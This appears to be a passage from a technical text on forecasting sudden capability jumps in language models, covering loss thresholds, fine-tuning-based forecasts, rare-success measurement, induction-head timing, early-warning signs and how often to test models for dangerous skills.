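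The weights stay fixed in this experiment. The system with two states is the image that a trained machine generates, and the field shifts the probabilities of different images. A comparable experiment on a language model would push its hidden states towards one topic during generation and then push them back. It could reveal hysteresis in the model's output but not in its training. The machines in this experiment went through continuous transitions during training, so hysteresis loops in a trained model don't imply that its training had to cross a barrier.

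### The nearest tests on language models

A brief search found no experiment that raised and lowered a language model's mixing ratio or amount of data and compared the threshold on the way up with the threshold on the way down. Such an experiment may exist, but the best-known studies of thresholds do not include one.

Several experiments cover part of a hysteresis loop. Dong's small copying networks showed little hysteresis, but the share of relevant examples was changed in one step, not gradually. The "ungrokking" experiments of Varma and colleagues covered the downward half of the loop, in which a network loses the rule when trained on less data. Completing that loop would require comparing the amount of data at which a network loses the rule with the amount at which a network that has only memorised its examples learns it.

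The BERT models trained with a penalty on grammatical attention are the most promising case in a language model, because they stayed worse after the penalty was removed. Researchers could use the strength of the penalty as a control parameter, raising it slowly in a normal model until the attention pattern collapses and then lowering it until the pattern returns. They could also interpolate between a normal model and one that had settled on the other strategy, provided both came from the same early checkpoint. If the loss rose along the straight line between them, researchers could then look for a curved path without a rise.

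## Forecasting a jump before it happens

The tests for a barrier need a model that already has the skill, so they cannot be used to forecast a jump while every available model still lacks it. A forecast can concern possibility (the smallest model or amount of data with which training can produce the skill at all), probability (the share of runs of a given size that acquire the skill) or timing (the step at which a particular run acquires it).

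The smallest model size at which some training runs succeed can be far below the size at which most do. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, some runs succeeded once the models had three layers, but a majority succeeded only at larger sizes. Forecasting the score at a larger size therefore requires estimating both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Most forecasting methods use a single run at each size, so they can't separate the two.

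### Using the loss instead of the size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three co-authors pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

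On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were two collections of exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. This threshold can be converted into a model size. If the loss falls with the number of weights $N$ as $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^\alpha$, a model reaches a threshold $\eta$ at

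$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

If $L_\infty = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, a threshold of 2.2 requires about $10N_0$ weights, while a threshold of 2.1 requires about $21N_0$. An error of 0.1 nats (the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms) in the threshold therefore changes the forecast size by a factor of about two.

The method also needs at least one model that has crossed the threshold. A developer could train a small model for unusually long, find the loss at which it acquires a skill, and use that loss as the threshold for a larger model in the same family. The value 2.2 is of little use to other developers, because losses on different text or with different tokenisers aren't comparable.

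Later work found that the relation between loss and performance is often irregular even within one study. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, went up and down, varied too much between models or showed no trend.

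The text used to measure the loss also mattered. When the loss was measured on text from C4, a web collection, models pretrained on another web collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner than models pretrained on C4 at CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The order reversed when the loss was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different trends for three of them. Performance on CommonsenseQA, for example, improved steadily in one study but not in the other, where the questions had fewer answer options.

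The 39% measures how often a simple curve fits. This differs from forecast accuracy because a curve can fit the small models and still miss the large one. Some noisy trends might also become clear over a wider range of losses. Still, the result is a good reason to recheck a loss threshold whenever the training text, the validation text or the test format changes.

### Fine-tuning a model that still fails

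Fine-tuning offers a way to forecast a threshold that no ordinary model in a family has crossed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned checkpoints of open models on a task and found that its threshold moved to weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved it further. They described the score with a flat line that bends upwards at a loss $E$:

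$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha}+C$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss of the checkpoint, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Lowering $D$ to the few worked examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without fine-tuning. For example, if $\alpha=1$, $k=0.05$ and $C=1.9$, the bend is at a loss of 2.31 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.20 with 400, and the forecast for a prompt with five examples is 1.98.

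Snell and colleagues fitted this curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the measured bend. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method still worked. It could forecast the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU (a test in 57 subjects), 3.9 times less on GSM8K (school mathematics), 2.3 times less on CoLA (judging grammar) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

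These lead times are useful, but the test is fairly lenient because it counts an error of 0.1 nats as a success, and in the example above an error that large halves or doubles the forecast size. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded. The fitted checkpoints all came from a single pretraining run, so the method doesn't estimate how often another run would acquire the skill.

Snell and colleagues made a forecast for a harder task, solving the programming problems in APPS. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights solved at most 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers forecast that the skill would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because no Llama 2 model is that large.

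The threshold also depends on the pretraining text. OpenLLaMA's second version differs from the first only in its pretraining text, yet it rose above chance on MMLU earlier, as the method forecast. Measuring both versions' loss on the same C4 text made them comparable, but their thresholds still differed.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out a skill that the model already has in some form, or speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later. It could also work like the higher mixing ratio that let smaller models learn in the experiments with biographies in web text, since fine-tuning briefly raises the task's share of the data to nearly 100%. Whatever the reason, if a model succeeds after fine-tuning, a lack of capacity can't explain why models of its size fail without it.

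### Measuring very rare successes

A model that seems to fail completely may still succeed once in thousands of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues measured such low success rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method called PassUntil. They sampled answers to each question until one or two were correct, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the model needed $K$ attempts to get $r$ correct answers, they estimated its success rate on that question as $r/K$.

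If the loss on every token of the answer falls as the same power of model size, the success rate should follow

$$p(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

A plot of $\ln(-\ln p)$ against $\ln N$ is then a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion weights and forecast the success rates of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted one curve to the average over each test, and also a separate curve to each question, using the loss on the correct answer where successes were too rare:

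| Test | Measured success rate | Error of one curve | Error of separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

HumanEval is a programming test, and in Emoji Movie the model has to name the film that a row of emojis describes. The errors are relative to the measured rate, and the often-quoted error of 0.05% is the smallest of the four. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, and its success rate never exceeded 6%. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can track a skill while it is still well below a useful level, but it doesn't test a forecast of the jump.

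Stopping at the first success also overstates low rates. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average of $1/K$ over many questions, where $K$ is the number of attempts, is about 0.7%, because a few early successes raise the average. Continuing until there are $r$ successes, with $r$ at least two, and estimating the rate as $(r-1)/(K-1)$ removes this bias, except for any caused by the limit on attempts. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing already gives a high success rate.

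A straight line doesn't fit some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to follow an unusual pattern from its prompt. On five of them, improvement accelerated faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes to measure. Each task had only 20 questions, but the result suggests a serious problem for forecasts.

They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for one task and that the best of them determines its success. In a made-up example, one mechanism has $-\ln p = 10N^{-0.1}$ and improves slowly, while another has $-\ln p = 30N^{-0.6}$ and starts worse but improves faster:

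| Relative model size | Success of the slow mechanism | Success of the fast mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 62% |

A researcher with models of sizes 1 to 5 would see almost only the slow mechanism and forecast a success rate of 0.2% at size 100, when the true rate is 15%. The forecast is far too low even though neither mechanism jumps and there is no barrier. Hu and colleagues found that a curve with two mechanisms fitted their results better, but this is weak support for the explanation, since a curve with twice as many adjustable numbers usually fits better.

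A long chain of reasoning steps would not produce this acceleration. If every step follows the formula at its own rate, the easy steps improve first and the slowest one eventually limits the whole answer, so improvement slows down.

Researchers can also look for simpler tasks that improve earlier and whose scores track the skill of interest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* includes these proxy tasks in its overview of forecasting methods. They have the same weakness as the slow mechanism in the example, because their relation to the skill may change once a different mechanism takes over.

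### Predicting the step

For induction heads, researchers can predict the timing from the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million weights and also examined public Pythia models with up to 7 billion. They measured how strongly the best head attended to the right token in a repeated random sequence, and dated its formation by the first bend in that curve. If each batch contains $B$ passages of $C$ tokens, their fitted rule for the number of steps is

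$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference. The rule gives these forecasts:

| Passages per batch | Tokens per passage | Step | Tokens read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | about 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | about 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | about 390 | 820 million |

The last row corresponds to the batches used for Pythia. Larger batches bring the change forward in steps but delay it in tokens.

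Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This makes the rule look more precise than it is. Both numbers are step counts multiplied by tokens per step, which varied about 4,000-fold between runs, so even a poor rule for the number of steps could give a high correlation. The consistent timing is more convincing, as it hardly varied across three seeds in each of six settings. A rare, memoryless escape would have produced much more scattered times.

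They also predicted whether induction heads would form at all. They generated text in which they controlled how often a token that had appeared before came up again, and how reliably the same token followed it. In 60 training runs, the boundary was roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The fitted boundary is at a reliability of 37% if 10% of the tokens are such repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. The measured boundary was somewhat lower in places, since heads already formed with 10% repeats and 30% reliability. The timing rule applies only on the side of the boundary where heads form.

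The success in forecasting induction heads doesn't extend to every skill that uses copying. In the repeated Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues found that models learned to complete a particular string at very different times depending on the seed, though larger models learned it earlier on average. A model may have induction heads long before it uses them correctly on a given prompt.

### Whether an abrupt transition gives any warning

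Lavie and colleagues point out that if a skill appears without warning, a model may enter a higher risk class before anyone has prepared for it. A first-order transition, like the one in their copy head, seems to be the worst case, because someone who watches only the preferred state sees little sign of the switch.

However, the competing state exists before the switch, as a shallower minimum. In the earlier free-energy example, the exact solution was still very improbable at 3,500 examples, but its disadvantage in free energy had shrunk from 24.5 at 1,000 examples to 5.8. Anyone who knew the loss and complexity of both solutions could have forecast the switch, so a theory of the boundary can predict a transition even when the preferred state shows no sign of it.

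Nobody can calculate such a free energy for a large language model. But a researcher could fine-tune models of different sizes until they have the skill, then train them on ordinary text and see whether the skill lasts. If the smallest model loses it within a few hundred steps, the next within several thousand, and the largest not at all, the skilled state is becoming more stable as models grow. This trend could appear while models trained only on ordinary text still fail to learn the skill. Larger models could also show it just by forgetting more slowly, so the training on ordinary text would have to be long.

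The state of a training run can also differ from the preferred state. A run may be moving steadily towards the skill while its score stays flat, as in grokking, where a hidden solution grows before test accuracy rises. If a measure of the hidden solution grows like the skill in the saddle example, two measurements are enough for a rough forecast. For example, a measure that rises from 0.0001 at step 10,000 to 0.001 at step 12,000 is growing tenfold every 2,000 steps, so it should reach one half at about step 18,000.

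To forecast a jump, researchers must know what to measure before it happens, which is difficult. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply the measure to old checkpoints. Changes in the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of a solution, have also been linked to transitions only in retrospect so far. In a fairer test, researchers would derive a measure from a small model, leave it unchanged, and publish a forecast for a larger model before training it.

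Physicists have a more general warning sign that doesn't require knowledge of the new state. If someone pushes a system slightly away from its resting state, the deviation $\delta$ shrinks as

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\kappa\,\delta$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature at the bottom of the well. The recovery time is $1/\kappa$. In the earlier example of a second-order transition, with the energy $\frac{a q^2}{2}+\frac{q^4}{4}$, the curvature at $q=0$ is $a$. As $a$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, the recovery time grows from 1 to 10 and then to 100. Random kicks also cause larger fluctuations, whose variance grows in proportion to $1/a$ until the transition is very close. This is critical slowing down. A plot of $1/(\text{recovery time})$ against $a$ would be a straight line that reaches zero at the transition, so a researcher could extend it from a safe distance.

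Slowing recovery works less well as a warning of first-order transitions, because the system can leave the old well while recovery is still fast. On the tilted track, the recovery time reaches ten times its starting value only at a tilt of about 0.38, long after noise has carried most marbles across. The warning comes in time only if the noise is weak enough that the marble stays in the well until the well has almost disappeared.

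In ordinary pretraining, the model size and data mixture usually stay fixed, so no control parameter slowly approaches a critical value. Developers also reduce the step size during training. Halving it doubles the number of steps a model needs to recover from a small disturbance, and this slower recovery would look like a warning of a jump. Lavie and colleagues' copy head with linear attention would be a good test case for the method because its transition is continuous.

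### How often developers should test

The lead time of a forecast limits how far apart tests for dangerous skills can be. Suppose fine-tuned checks can reveal a threshold at up to 1.9 times the current compute, the shortest lead that Snell and colleagues found. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute, a test falls within that range before the threshold only about 46% of the time. Testing after every doubling raises this to 93%. To fit two tests into the range, which seems sensible given the failed forecast on GSM8K, compute can grow by at most a factor of $\sqrt{1.9}$, or about 1.4, between tests.

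For a single model in training, compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so tests spaced a factor of 1.4 apart in compute would come at roughly 26%, 36%, 51%, 71% and 100% of the run. The tests would need to be even closer together to give the developer time to finish each one and act on it. Dangerous skills are usually more complex than the four benchmarks, so a lead of 1.9 is an example, not a safe default.

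Some changes will still fall between tests. OLMo's first public checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues think its induction heads had probably formed by then. A jump that depends on a rare fluctuation has no fixed date to forecast. Regular tests limit how long the new skill goes unnoticed, on average to half the time between tests, but they can't guarantee a warning before it appears.

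Fitting a line to scores from one run at each of a few sizes is a poor basis for these decisions. Suppose that a developer instead trains 20 small models at each of three sizes, each double the last, and that 1, 4 and 11 of them acquire a skill. The log-odds of success rise by about 1.6 per doubling, which suggests a success rate of around 85% at the next size. With one run per size, the developer would most likely have seen failure at the first two sizes and either result at the third. The 85% is still uncertain, and Zhao and colleagues found a task on which wider models succeeded less often over part of the range. But even if the forecast is wrong, the 1 success in 20 at the smallest size shows that the skill is possible.

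Testing fine-tuned copies can show what repeated runs miss. If all 20 ordinary models fail but a fine-tuned copy succeeds, the model is large enough for the skill, and a change in data or training time may be enough to bring it out. If the model's weights are public, the fine-tuned result also bears directly on safety, because anyone can repeat the fine-tuning.

Very low success rates matter too when a model has many users. A harmful request that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would succeed about ten times in a million. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Jones and colleagues (2025) that estimates such risks from the highest probabilities of harmful answers in a small sample of requests. These probabilities grew predictably enough with the number of requests to allow extrapolation over up to three orders of magnitude. The method forecasts how often a finished model will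 misbehave in use, not what a larger model will learn.

A failed fine-tuning check is harder to interpret than a successful one because the examples may be too few or poorly chosen. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as agent tasks that require planning and tool use. A developer could test those skills separately, but success on each one doesn't show that the model can combine them.
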